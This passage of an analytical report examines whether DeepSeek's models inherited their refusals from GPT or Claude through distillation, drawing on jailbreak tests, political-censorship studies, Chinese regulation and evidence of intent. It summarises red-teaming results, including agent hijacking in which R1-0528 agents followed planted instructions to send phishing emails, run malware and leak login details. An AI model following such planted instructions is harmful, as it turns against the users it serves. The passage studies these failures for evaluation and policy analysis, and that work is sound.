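| 7B | From the 70B student | 53.4% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| 7B | From GPT-3.5 | 95.2% | 96.8% | 14.5% |
| 8B | None | 46.6% | 48.8% | 40.4% |
| 8B | From the 70B student | 62.3% | 62.8% | 40.5% |
| 8B | From GPT-3.5 | 98.1% | 97.2% | 17.4% |

A DeepSeek model can evidently become very cautious by copying an OpenAI model's text. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-3.5's strict moderation. The lack of reasoning in the new data may matter as much. It could have taught the students to answer immediately, which made them safe in the earlier experiment even without training. Answering without reasoning would also explain why their LiveCodeBench scores fell by more than half, although neither student did worse on two other programming tests, HumanEval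 and MBPP. A developer trying to build a strong reasoning model would notice that fall and probably wouldn't release the model.

### Would a Western teacher leave similar traces?

R1 clearly passed on one kind of refusal to the models distilled from it. *R1dacted* (2025) tested all six distilled models on 10,030 politically sensitive prompts. In one of its examples, a distilled model avoids the question by introducing itself as DeepSeek-R1 and referring the user to the official documentation. Alibaba and Meta, which made the base models, would not have trained a model to reply like that, so the text almost certainly came from DeepSeek's data. A V3 refusal that recited OpenAI's policy would be comparable evidence that the refusal came from OpenAI's models.

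A teacher model may also influence how its student's reasoning leads to a refusal. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that small differences in the first sentence of a distilled model's chain of thought can determine whether it refuses. The same patterns appeared in other models distilled from the same teacher. Anthropic has Claude's full reasoning, so it could check whether openings typical of Claude affect V4.1-Flash in the same way.

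Harm refusals are less useful for identifying a model's teacher. R1's students were much less cautious than R1 on StrongREJECT, even though all their fine-tuning data came from DeepSeek's set. So a low refusal rate is weak evidence against copying, as it was with o1-mini's students. The students that began as base models resemble V3-Base most closely, and their results vary. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* found that distillation from R1 made the 32B Qwen model more resistant to the suffix attack but hardly helped the 14B one.

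The comparison with DeepSeek's own models has limits. V3-Base has almost ten times as many parameters as the largest student. In the RealSafe-R1 experiment, the larger students learned better which requests to refuse, so V3 might reproduce a teacher's judgement more accurately than they did. DeepSeek also says it trained V3 and R1 further with reinforcement learning, including a safety reward for R1. The six students had no reinforcement learning, so their refusals show the effect of fine-tuning alone.

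The teacher models also differ. R1 writes out long reasoning that its students can copy, and it often complies even when that reasoning mentions a risk. ChatGPT and Claude refuse more readily, and customers usually see their answers without the full reasoning. Training on those answers could teach a student to refuse more than R1's data did, but only if the prompts included harmful requests. DeepSeek's accusers describe mostly requests for reasoning, coding and grading, which would have produced a dataset with as few refusals as the one DeepSeek made from R1.

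## Outside safety tests of DeepSeek's models

Security companies, university researchers and a US government agency have tested several of DeepSeek's full-size models, including V3, R1 and V4-Pro. Most of them set out to measure how safe the models are, not to find where the refusals came from. Their results are still relevant to that question, because refusals copied from another model should differ in some ways from those DeepSeek developed itself.

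### What each explanation predicts

| Behaviour | If DeepSeek copied GPT's or Claude's refusals | If DeepSeek trained the refusals itself |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Resembles the teacher's | DeepSeek's own, or generic |
| Borderline requests refused | Mostly the teacher's choices | Follow DeepSeek's own risk categories |
| Harmless requests refused by mistake | Mostly the teacher's mistakes | Different mistakes |
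| Jailbreaks, rarer languages, agent tasks | Refusals weaken | Refusals weaken unless DeepSeek trained for these cases |
| Sensitive Chinese political subjects | The model answers | The model refuses or repeats the state's position |

Outside testers have mostly measured how DeepSeek's models respond to jailbreaks. Weakness under jailbreaks is almost no evidence either way about whether the models' safety behaviour came from Western models, because it is common whoever wrote the safety data. A close match with another company's choices on borderline requests would be strong evidence that it did, because a model is unlikely to reproduce those choices by accident.

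### Cisco's 50 prompts

Soon after R1 came out, researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, a security firm that Cisco had bought, tested it on 50 harmful requests drawn at random from the 400 in HarmBench. They used a program that searches automatically for jailbreaks. Cisco reports that it succeeded on all 50 requests for less than $50 in total. A request counted as a success if the program found any jailbreak that worked, so the result measures how well R1 resists a persistent attacker, not how it responds to plain requests.

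Fifty prompts is a small sample. If R1 could resist the program on a share *p* of all such requests, the chance of 50 successes in a row would be (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

so the result is compatible with R1 resisting up to about 6% of the time.

The same program succeeded on 26% of the requests with OpenAI's o1 and 36% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. SecurityWeek says the comparison also included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, and that only DeepSeek's model reached 100%. But commenters on Cisco's post pointed out that its chart showed Llama and GPT-4o doing little better, and one gave ChatGPT's figure as 86%.

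If the GPT-4o figure is right, it matters more than the o1 result to the question of whether R1 inherited its safety behaviour, because the American agencies' list of DeepSeek's alleged teacher models includes GPT-4 variants but not o1. A perfect copy of GPT-4o would have complied with about 43 of the 50 requests, not far from R1's 50. A company that had done little safety training of its own would have got much the same result.

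Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's training methods, including distillation, may have compromised R1's safety. The distillation Cisco described was DeepSeek's use of R1 to make smaller models, not copying from Western models, and it cannot have changed R1 itself. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells a product for protecting AI systems and used the post to recommend third-party safeguards.

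### The US government's evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a larger evaluation on 30 September 2025. It compared R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

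CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads while doing a task for a user. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over users' login details.

Training on another model's refusals could produce this weakness, because those refusals are examples of how to answer a user's dangerous question, not how to handle a dangerous email that appears during an ordinary task. DeepSeek says its own safety data for R1 also consisted of questions and answers, so in-house training could leave the same gap.

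The American models in this comparison are poor substitutes for the ones DeepSeek could have distilled. GPT-5 and Opus 4 came out after the original V3 and R1, and GPT-5 also came out after R1-0528. Part of the difference between 94% and 8% therefore reflects what American developers had learned about resisting jailbreaks by 2025. A comparison with the 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Claude would be a better test of whether DeepSeek's models inherited their safety behaviour.

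The evaluation also had a political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to assess Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as showing that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The jailbreak figure is still believable, because DeepSeek's own tests of R1 without its filter found that 85.9% of replies to jailbreak prompts were unsafe.

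CAISI has published less about the safety of later DeepSeek models. In its May 2026 evaluation of V4-Pro, CAISI reported on capability and cost and put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, but it gave no jailbreak, hijacking or political results. As of early December 2026, NIST lists no newer evaluation devoted to DeepSeek.

DeepSeek V4 does appear as a comparison model in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2, a rival Chinese model, answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones. V4 was one of those other Chinese models, so it must have answered more of the questions than GLM-5.2. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than the other Chinese models against jailbreaks and hijacking.

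### Tests of V3.2 and V4-Pro

The most detailed outside test of V4-Pro's refusals comes from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. For *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent V4-Pro requests about cyberattacks, terrorism and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons through DeepSeek's official API. The model refused every direct request. With each of three jailbreaks, the researchers got harmful answers 98% to 100% of the time in every subject area. They argue from this result that developers should secure open models before release, because nobody can patch a copy that someone has already downloaded.

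V4-Pro thus refuses every plain harmful request, but its refusals give almost no protection against an attacker. This pattern would result from shallow, copied refusals, but also from in-house training on many plain harmful requests and few jailbreaks.

One of the three jailbreaks had circulated publicly as an attack on V3.2, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro. DeepSeek may have carried over safety data, or its weaknesses, from one generation to the next. If so, DeepSeek's earlier models would be the immediate source of V4-Pro's refusals, whatever those models had learned from. The test is weak evidence for this because the researchers did not try the jailbreak on other companies' models, such as Llama or Mistral. If it also worked on those, its success on V4-Pro would not suggest that anything had been carried over from V3.2.

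V3.2 did slightly better than the American model GPT-4o in a test with robots. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tried five kinds of jailbreak on language models that planned a robot's actions. Without any added safeguard, 41.91% of the malicious instructions led to the harmful outcome with V3.2 as the planner, compared with 47.74% with GPT-4o. Some of the difference could come from planning ability, because a model that tries to carry out a harmful task and fails also scores as safe. Still, the result shows that DeepSeek's models are not always far less safe than American ones, particularly older ones like GPT-4o.

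### Political refusals

The prediction about political refusals is the easiest to check, and *R1dacted* provides the most direct evidence. Its researchers came from two American universities and the group GFW Report, and had funding from the US National Science Foundation and DARPA, a Pentagon research agency. They collected questions about sensitive Chinese subjects from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and removed any that GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3-mini-high or Llama 3 8B treated as harmful. Of the rest, they kept the 10,030 that R1 would not answer properly. R1 cannot have learned to avoid these questions by copying how those three models respond to them.

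In 97.3% of the 10,030 cases, R1 gave a standard statement in praise of China or its government. For example, it answered a question about the history of Taiwan's independence movement by calling Taiwan "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory". In the other 2.7% it refused outright. These prompts were spread unevenly across subjects, so to compare categories fairly, the researchers had GPT-4.1 generate 30 questions for each of 96 categories. R1 censored every question in 66 categories, and its lowest rate was 67%, on the Great Leap Forward.

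V3 was much less strict. It censored 13.4% of the original 10,030 prompts, and most of its outright refusals concerned Tiananmen Square.

Studies that compare several developers support the same conclusion. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, the Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of them and the Western models at most 3%. A Chinese model that exactly copied a Western model's behaviour would also have refused no more than about 3%, so at least 27 percentage points of the Chinese models' refusal rates must have another source. Pan and Xu caution that their study does not establish that Chinese regulation caused the difference, but tracing inheritance only requires showing that the extra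 refusals did not come from the Western models.

Some tests labelled political do not isolate this behaviour. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Promptfoo, an American AI security firm, asked DeepSeek 1,156 questions and concluded that Communist Party policy was shaping even the open model. *R1dacted* examined a public set of 1,156 prompts, apparently the same one, and found that o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them. Many were requests for harmful help in a Chinese setting, which an American model would also decline. Only about 200 of the prompts could distinguish a political refusal from a harm refusal.

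### English, Chinese and other languages

R1's political refusals depend partly on the language of the question. The researchers behind *R1dacted* translated their prompts and tested R1 again:

| Language | Prompts censored |
|---|---|
| English | 100% |
| Chinese | 99.6% |
| Korean | 81.3% |
| Farsi | 61.2% |

The English figure is 100% because they had selected the prompts that way, so the table cannot show whether R1 is stricter in English or in Chinese. CAISI's tests suggest that it is stricter in Chinese. They used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that V3.1 repeated Communist Party narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. In a later test with more questions, CAISI found that R1-0528,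 when tested in Chinese, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, and called it the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

Pan and Xu found that all the models, including Western ones, refused more often in Chinese, but that the language mattered less than where the developer was based. Chinese web text may explain some of the language difference, but not why models from Chinese developers refuse so much more than Western ones when asked the same question in the same language.

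DeepSeek also seems to have tightened its political controls over time. China Media Project, citing data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai, reported that R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most strictly controlled release up to that point. The company CTGT found that V4-Flash refused politically sensitive questions or gave answers favourable to China (Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*). CTGT built a less censored model from V4-Flash's outputs, so it has an interest in showing that V4-Flash was censored.

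The political training may affect other tasks too. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, summarises a study by the security company CrowdStrike in which DeepSeek's models were prone to write flawed code when a prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to Beijing. FDD interprets this as the models acting on the party line, but it could also be an unintended side effect of training against those subjects.

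### When R1 learned its political answers

DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 and its six distilled models on the same set of about 800,000 examples. Of the prompts that R1 censored, however, the distilled models censored only 0.15% to 0.30%. DeepSeek therefore probably taught R1 most of this censorship after the fine-tuning stage. The only later stage in its paper is the second round of reinforcement learning, which included the safety reward model. DeepSeek may also have done training that it did not describe. *DeepSeek for healthcare* attributes the pro-state bias to later training of this kind and notes that no public DeepSeek document explains it.

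The 800,000 examples may have contained political refusals that the smaller models failed to learn, although small models can learn such behaviour from very little data. *R1dacted* describes fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus censored answers about Taiwan. With 10 censored answers, the model censored 82% of new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. When the 10 added answers were all the same flat refusal, the rate was 98.5%. DeepSeek's set was far larger, so a handful of political examples could still have had little effect.

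R1 was also safer than its distilled models on StrongREJECT, a test of how models respond to harmful requests, though by a smaller margin. If DeepSeek had copied refusals from ChatGPT as training examples, they would probably have been in the fine-tuning data that R1 shared with those models. R1's extra caution more likely came from the later training stage, where DeepSeek used its own safety labels, or from a filter if the testers ran R1 through DeepSeek's API.

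### Home-made refusals can be shallow too

R1's political refusals are a useful control because DeepSeek almost certainly did not get them from an American model. They also weaken on unfamiliar kinds of request. R1 censored far fewer questions in Farsi than in Chinese, and the researchers saw no censorship when they asked it to summarise or translate 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects.

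If refusals that DeepSeek developed on its own also fail when the task or language changes, the same failure in its harm refusals is not evidence of copying. The jailbreak results from Cisco, CAISI and FAR.AI fit the inheritance prediction, but they hardly make inheritance more likely.

When R1 censors a political question, it normally leaves its chain of thought empty and goes straight to the prepared answer, whereas with harmful requests it often reasons about the risk and then complies. DeepSeek seems to have trained R1 more thoroughly on the political answers than on refusing harmful requests, or at least in a way that bypasses reasoning.

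### The stock refusal and the service's error message

One of R1's outright political refusals, to a question about the significance of Tiananmen Square, ends with "I am an AI assistant designed to provide helpful and harmless responses". The wording sounds like an American model's refusal to help build a bomb. Anthropic used "helpful and harmless" in the title of a well-known 2022 paper on training assistants, and other developers have since adopted the phrase.

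DeepSeek could have picked up the phrase from Claude's or ChatGPT's answers, web pages or research papers. DeepSeek, or a model it trained, used this common Western wording to refuse a question about Tiananmen that Western models answer, which shows that a refusal's wording and its subject can have different sources. If a DeepSeek model refused a harmful request in the same words, that would therefore be poor evidence that DeepSeek had also copied the American companies' choice of what to refuse.

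DeepSeek's hosted service can respond quite differently. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked R1 through the API, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from articles that the Chinese authorities had suppressed. The service returned the error "Content Exists Risk" for four topics and nothing for eight. The error contains no apology or mention of being an assistant, so it probably came from a filter rather than R1.

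In a further 72 cases (11.1%), R1 discussed the topic in its chain of thought but gave an answer containing none of the topic's keywords. With the 12 blocked topics, that makes 13% of the total, far below the rates in *R1dacted*. Qiu and colleagues suggest that *R1dacted* tested distilled models with stricter moderation. That cannot be right, because the distilled models in *R1dacted* hardly censored anything. A better explanation is that the two studies counted different things. An answer that named the topic and then repeated the government's position would count as censored in *R1dacted*, but not in the keyword test.

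### Why the weights and the service need separate tests

Suppose a model refuses a share *m* of requests, and the service's filter blocks a share *f* of the replies that the model would otherwise have given. A user of the service then sees refusals at the rate

$$H = m + (1 - m)f$$

If the service refuses 90% of requests (*H*), the model might refuse all of those itself with no filter, or it might refuse only 10%, with a filter that blocks 89% of the rest. A claim that the model inherited its safety behaviour concerns the model's own refusal rate (*m*), which cannot be calculated from a test of the service alone. In DeepSeek's own figures for R1 on ordinary questions, *m* was 5.6% and *H* was 27.3%, so the filter blocked about 23% of the requests the model did not refuse (*f*).

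*R1dacted* found that DeepSeek's web chatbot censored many prompts that the local model answered. The difference was greater for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, which clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts when run locally but was much stricter on Alibaba's website.

FAR.AI's test of V4-Pro is harder to classify because it used the API. Nearly every jailbreak succeeded, so any filter running there in May 2026 did little to stop them. DeepSeek did not offer its app's safety checks to API customers as an add-on until November, which also suggests that the test measured mostly the model. But the error messages from early 2025 show that the API has had at least some filtering of political subjects.

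Another company hosting a model can add its own filter. The V3 figures in *R1dacted*, for example, came from Microsoft's Azure service. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI avoided both problems by downloading the Chinese models and running them on its own servers, and it warned that tests through an API might give different results, especially on safety. But it tested the closed American models with their public filters on. Its comparison is therefore fair for someone choosing between a self-hosted DeepSeek model and a commercial American one, but it overstates how much the models themselves differ.

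If DeepSeek relayed requests to Claude in July 2026, as Anthropic alleges, a test run on DeepSeek's hosted service at that time could also have measured Claude by mistake. FAR.AI published its results in May, before the alleged relaying.

### Comparisons nobody has made

The tests confirm that DeepSeek's political refusals had a source other than Western models, and that its harm refusals are weak under jailbreaks. Cisco, CAISI and FAR.AI published attack success rates but did not test the predictions that could best identify a teacher model. They did not compare the wording of DeepSeek's refusals with GPT's or Claude's, or report which harmless requests the models refused by mistake. They also did not report whether DeepSeek's models and a suspected teacher refused the same borderline requests.

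A fair test of that last point needs a balanced set of requests. Suppose researchers find 50 requests that only GPT-4o refuses and 50 that only Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuses, and put all 100 to V3's weights. If V3 has no connection with either and refuses a share *r* of both groups, the number of times it agrees with GPT-4o will be about

$$50r + 50(1 - r) = 50$$

whatever *r* is, so V3's general level of caution cannot produce a false match. Chance would move the count by about 5 in either direction. Agreement on 65 or more would therefore be hard to dismiss as luck. The researchers would also have to run Llama or Mistral on the same requests, since unrelated developers might share GPT-4o's view of what is dangerous.

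Researchers could test for the influence of DeepSeek's own policy in a similar way, by asking its models how to set up a VPN. DeepSeek's filter rules forbid teaching people to get around network restrictions, while ChatGPT and Claude readily explain VPN setup. If V3 or R1 refused when run from the weights with no filter, the refusal would more likely come from DeepSeek's rules than from Western models.

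## What copied safety behaviour says about DeepSeek's intent

Even if these tests showed that V3 took its harm refusals from GPT-4o, they would not show whether DeepSeek wanted those refusals. "Intent" here means the behaviour that a developer chooses, pays for and maintains, because outsiders cannot check a developer's private attitudes. In this sense, a company can intend a refusal because it fears a regulator, wants to reassure customers or worries about people making nerve agents.

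### Why copied refusals might show nothing

A model's refusals are evidence of its developer's intent only if the model would have behaved differently had the developer wanted something else. If V3 refuses because its training text contained ChatGPT's refusals, then its refusals reflect OpenAI's decisions. V3 would refuse just as often whether DeepSeek wanted refusals or had never thought about them. In that case, the refusals are not evidence of DeepSeek's intent.

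That argument holds for the moment when a model learns the refusals, but DeepSeek trained and tested its models further before releasing them, and could have weakened the refusals then. Leaving a behaviour in place is a choice if the developer knows it is there, even if the developer doesn't know where it came from. DeepSeek knew how often V3 and R1 refused without the filter, because it published its own measurements.

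Keeping a behaviour is still weaker evidence than building it. Let *V* be what refusals are worth to DeepSeek in money, counting customers, legal risk and anything else it cares about. Let *B* be the cost of building them and *C* the cost of removing them once they exist. If DeepSeek acts on these values, then

$$\text{building shows } V \ge B, \qquad \text{keeping shows } V \ge -C, \qquad \text{removing shows } V \le -C$$

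Suppose building refusals into a model costs $500,000 and removing them costs $20,000. A company that builds them values them at $500,000 or more. Knowingly keeping inherited refusals shows only that a company wouldn't pay more than $20,000 to get rid of them, so it may not care about them either way.

Refusals also need maintenance, because later training on code and general instructions often weakens them. If a model family's refusals stayed strong through several rounds of such training, its developer probably worked to restore them. That would be much better evidence of intent than the fact that the models inherited refusals in the first place.

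A developer can copy another model's refusals to make its own model safer. Zhang, Loye and colleagues made a small DeepSeek model far more cautious using about 1,000 replies from GPT-4o. To do the same, DeepSeek would have had to write harmful prompts, collect the answers and risk losing its accounts. It would then have deliberately copied OpenAI's refusals, so a close match with GPT-4o would count in favour of intent. No accuser has reported that DeepSeek did this. The September 2026 advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI lists "coach/assistant capabilities" and material for supervised fine-tuning among the things DeepSeek took. Those categories could include refusals, but the agencies don't mention any.

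Another reply to the sceptic is that every developer's safety data imitates someone else's work. Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude, the list of principles it used in training, drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and rules DeepMind had written for its own chatbot. If borrowing ruled out intent, hardly any developer would have intended its model's refusals. But Anthropic chose those principles and trained Claude on them, whereas a developer whose web crawler merely picks up ChatGPT's refusals hasn't chosen them. Evidence that DeepSeek selected its refusals would therefore be more useful for judging its intent than evidence that they were original.

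### Four cases

| Case | What DeepSeek would have done | What it would reveal about intent |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals absorbed from web text | Crawled the web | Nothing about refusals |
| Refusals left in copied data unnoticed | Collected answers for another purpose and did not check them for refusals | It wanted the other skill and paid little attention to safety |
| Refusals kept on purpose | Found them and left them in, or selected them | At least tolerance, and more if it paid to keep them |
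| Refusals removed on purpose | Filtered them out or trained against them | It did not want the teacher's refusals, though it may have wanted others |

DeepSeek concedes that V3-Base's web data contained ChatGPT's answers, so the web-text case probably applies to some extent, whether or not the others do. It is the least informative about DeepSeek's intent, because the same is true of almost every developer that trains on recent web pages.

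Refusals left in by accident would reveal a little more about DeepSeek's intent. They would suggest that safety was a low priority in that dataset, because a company that cared a great deal about what its model refuses would look through its training examples and notice the refusals. In his April 2026 White House memo, reported by Axios, Michael Kratsios made the related point that foreign companies that build on copied capabilities "should have little confidence" in their models' integrity and reliability.

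American developers could also make the copied text misleading. In the September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers subtly alter their models' responses to suspected distillers. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation. If a DeepSeek model trained on altered answers, some of its odd behaviour could reflect an American company's intent.

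The reason for deliberately removing refusals matters when judging intent. A developer might delete every refusal from a set of programming examples to make its coding assistant more useful, then teach its own refusals in a separate stage. That developer would have replaced the teacher model's refusal policy with its own. Deleting the refusals without replacing them would be much stronger evidence that the developer wanted a model without limits.

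The six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 are close to that second situation. By its own account, DeepSeek already had the safety labels it had used to train R1, but it did not use them to train the six models. Testing distillation on its own was a reasonable scientific purpose. DeepSeek still chose to publish the models with weak refusals when it had the means to strengthen them.

### The requests for censorship-safe text

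The clearest evidence that DeepSeek used a Western model to shape its own models' refusals concerns politics. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive queries", including questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. The phrase could mean that Claude reworded the questions or that it wrote acceptable answers to them.

Claude answers questions about Chinese politics when a user asks them directly, so a student model that copied its ordinary replies would become more open about the subject. If Anthropic's description is accurate, DeepSeek instead told Claude what kind of text to write, and the result would have Claude's phrasing but follow DeepSeek's policy. A researcher who compared only writing style might wrongly conclude that DeepSeek had inherited its political caution from Anthropic. The request is better evidence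 of intent than the stylistic resemblance, because DeepSeek had to decide what to ask for.

This falls outside the four cases, since Claude had no such refusals for DeepSeek to absorb, overlook, keep or remove. DeepSeek would have been using Claude to build the behaviour. In the inequalities above, the requests show that *V* is at least what DeepSeek paid for them. That was probably a small sum, but it is evidence that DeepSeek valued the behaviour and didn't just tolerate it.

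Anthropic saw the requests in its own logs but inferred their purpose. It wrote that DeepSeek's aim was "likely" to train its models to steer conversations away from censored topics. DeepSeek could instead have used the text to train the filter on its hosted service, or to build a set of test questions for a regulator. Either use would still be an effort to control political content, so it would support the same conclusion about intent. But Anthropic traced the accounts to particular researchers, so the requests could also have been only for a small study that never reached a product, which would not support that conclusion.

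The requests also fit outsiders' earlier finding that DeepSeek's models avoid political questions that Western models answer. The requests can't explain any particular model's behaviour, because Anthropic did not date them. Anthropic also did not say how many of the 150,000 exchanges were of this kind.

Anthropic described no similar requests about weapons or cyberattacks. DeepSeek could have asked Claude to write example refusals of dangerous requests as easily as it asked for political text, so the omission is some evidence that it did not. The evidence is weak because Anthropic was summarising, and because an example of DeepSeek collecting safety refusals would have fit poorly with Anthropic's argument that distillation loses safeguards.

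### Lost safeguards and stripped safeguards

Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the protections that American companies build. This prediction is about the effects of distillation and doesn't depend on the developer's views about safety. The experiments with o1-mini's replies and with harmless training data give it some support, since students often ended up less cautious than their teachers. But some students did learn from GPT-3.5's refusals, so the prediction isn't always right.

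Kratsios went further in his memo, writing that distillation campaigns allow foreign actors to "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models" (the fullest published quotation is in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign' to Distill AI*). "Deliberately" makes this a claim about intent, but "allow" makes it a claim about what the actors could do, and the sentence doesn't say that anyone has done it. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) likewise says that such campaigns "can be used to remove" security protocols. According to Defense One (2026), the memo names no company, so it doesn't accuse DeepSeek in particular of stripping anything.

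Commentators have moved between the two claims. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* first says that distillation can erode safety training and that the original developer's guardrails "do not necessarily transfer". It later describes the extracted capabilities as "stripped of their safety constraints in the process". A reader could easily take the later phrase to mean that a Chinese company removed the safeguards, but the article offers evidence only that safeguards can get lost.

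"Strip" is a misleading word for distillation from text. Someone who stole Claude's weights would have a model that refuses, and would have to train the refusals out of it. A developer that collects Claude's answers starts with its own model, which has never had Claude's safeguards. Some of those safeguards, such as separate programs that screen requests, are not in the answers. DeepSeek would have stripped something only if it had deleted refusals from the collected text or trained its own model to stop refusing.

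Kratsios also alleged that the campaigns used jailbreaks to "expose proprietary information". That description fits attempts to obtain a model's hidden reasoning at least as well as attempts to obtain dangerous answers. The jailbreaks would reveal more about intent if a developer had used them to get instructions for making weapons from Claude and then trained on those instructions, because that would show it wanted a model willing to give them.

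DeepSeek's models don't behave as if the company had tried to remove every safeguard. In May 2026, V4-Pro refused every plain harmful request that FAR.AI sent it through DeepSeek's API. DeepSeek also describes a safety stage in R1's training. A company trying to get rid of refusals would have had no reason to add one. Too little investment, or the ordinary difficulty of preventing jailbreaks, better explains why the models are weak against them.

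Kratsios also alleges that distillation lets foreign actors undo mechanisms that keep models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". The evidence about DeepSeek is stronger for this accusation, because R1 gives the Chinese government's position on many subjects and DeepSeek's own training is the likely source. But DeepSeek would have added a political bias to its own model rather than removed neutrality from Claude.

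Uren (2026) reports in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that the Chinese embassy's reply to the White House addressed the charge of intellectual property theft. As Uren describes it, the reply did not answer the claim about safeguards.

### Refusals that Chinese law requires

DeepSeek might also train its models to refuse some requests in order to comply with Chinese law. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that, for example, incites subversion of the state, promotes terrorism or spreads ethnic hatred. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the problem by measures such as further training, and report it. Services that could influence public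 opinion must also pass a security assessment.

In early 2024, a Chinese government committee published TC260-003, a technical standard that set numerical requirements for these duties. A national standard, GB/T 45654, followed in 2025. Under the 2024 standard, a provider needs at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of those. DeepSeek could have used Claude's rewritten political questions to build that second set, though nobody has shown that it did.

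The standard measures only whether a model refuses, so a refusal copied from ChatGPT would count as much as one DeepSeek wrote. The questions the model must refuse cover political and social content and discrimination. Providers are also supposed to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, but the standard sets no refusal rate for such requests. Chinese law is therefore a very good explanation for DeepSeek's political refusals but only a partial one for its harm refusals.

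DeepSeek can have intent as defined here even when the law requires it to act, because it still chooses how to comply, pays for the training and maintains it. But its motive affects how much safety work to expect beyond what the law requires. A company that trains its models to refuse only because of Chinese rules has little reason to protect a model that someone downloads and runs in Brazil, or to worry about requests that the standard doesn't test. A company with its own reasons would do some of that work anyway.

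The difference between DeepSeek's service and its weights fits the legal explanation fairly well. Most of the flat refusals in DeepSeek's own test of R1 came from the filter on its hosted service, and the filter's rules explicitly mention local law and policy. The weights alone have less protection. But R1 also gives the Chinese state's position in English when run without that filter, to people whom the Chinese rules were not written to protect. DeepSeek may have found it easier to train one model for everyone, so these answers don't show that it wanted to censor foreigners.

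Other legal duties could explain DeepSeek's recent safety measures. In its risk policy of December 2026, the company disclosed an AI ethics committee with at least seven members. China's 2023 trial measures on ethics review in science and technology already require a committee of at least that size at organisations that do ethically sensitive AI research. The policy's four risk areas are also nearly the same as those in the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. DeepSeek may have created the committee and chosen the risk areas to satisfy regulators, though a company that cared about the risks could sensibly have adopted both.

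### Evidence that would separate the explanations

We would expect DeepSeek to act differently over time depending on whether its models' safety behaviour was inherited by accident, added to meet a legal duty, or chosen as the company's own policy. The table lists observations that would help tell these explanations apart, and what is publicly known about each observation.

| Observation | What it would suggest | Evidence for DeepSeek |
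|---|---|---|
| Spending on safety data and tests | Refusals the company chose | Labelled answers for R1, by its own account; an outside evaluation it commissioned in 2026 |
| Safer behaviour from one version to the next | Maintenance | V4-Pro improved between April and August 2026 |
| Fixes after outside criticism | Maintenance | Mixed |
| Strong refusals in the weights, not just the service | A policy that goes beyond legal duty | Mostly lacking under attack |
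| Requests asking a rival's model for harm refusals | Deliberate copying | None reported |
| Refusals deleted from copied data and not replaced | Deliberate removal | None reported |

DeepSeek commissioned the outside evaluation from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and had no power to revise or veto the findings. A company interested only in appearances would probably have wanted more control. The evaluation found that the August version of V4-Pro was substantially safer than the April one. For example, it was much more likely to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, though still clearly less likely to do so than the other companies' models.

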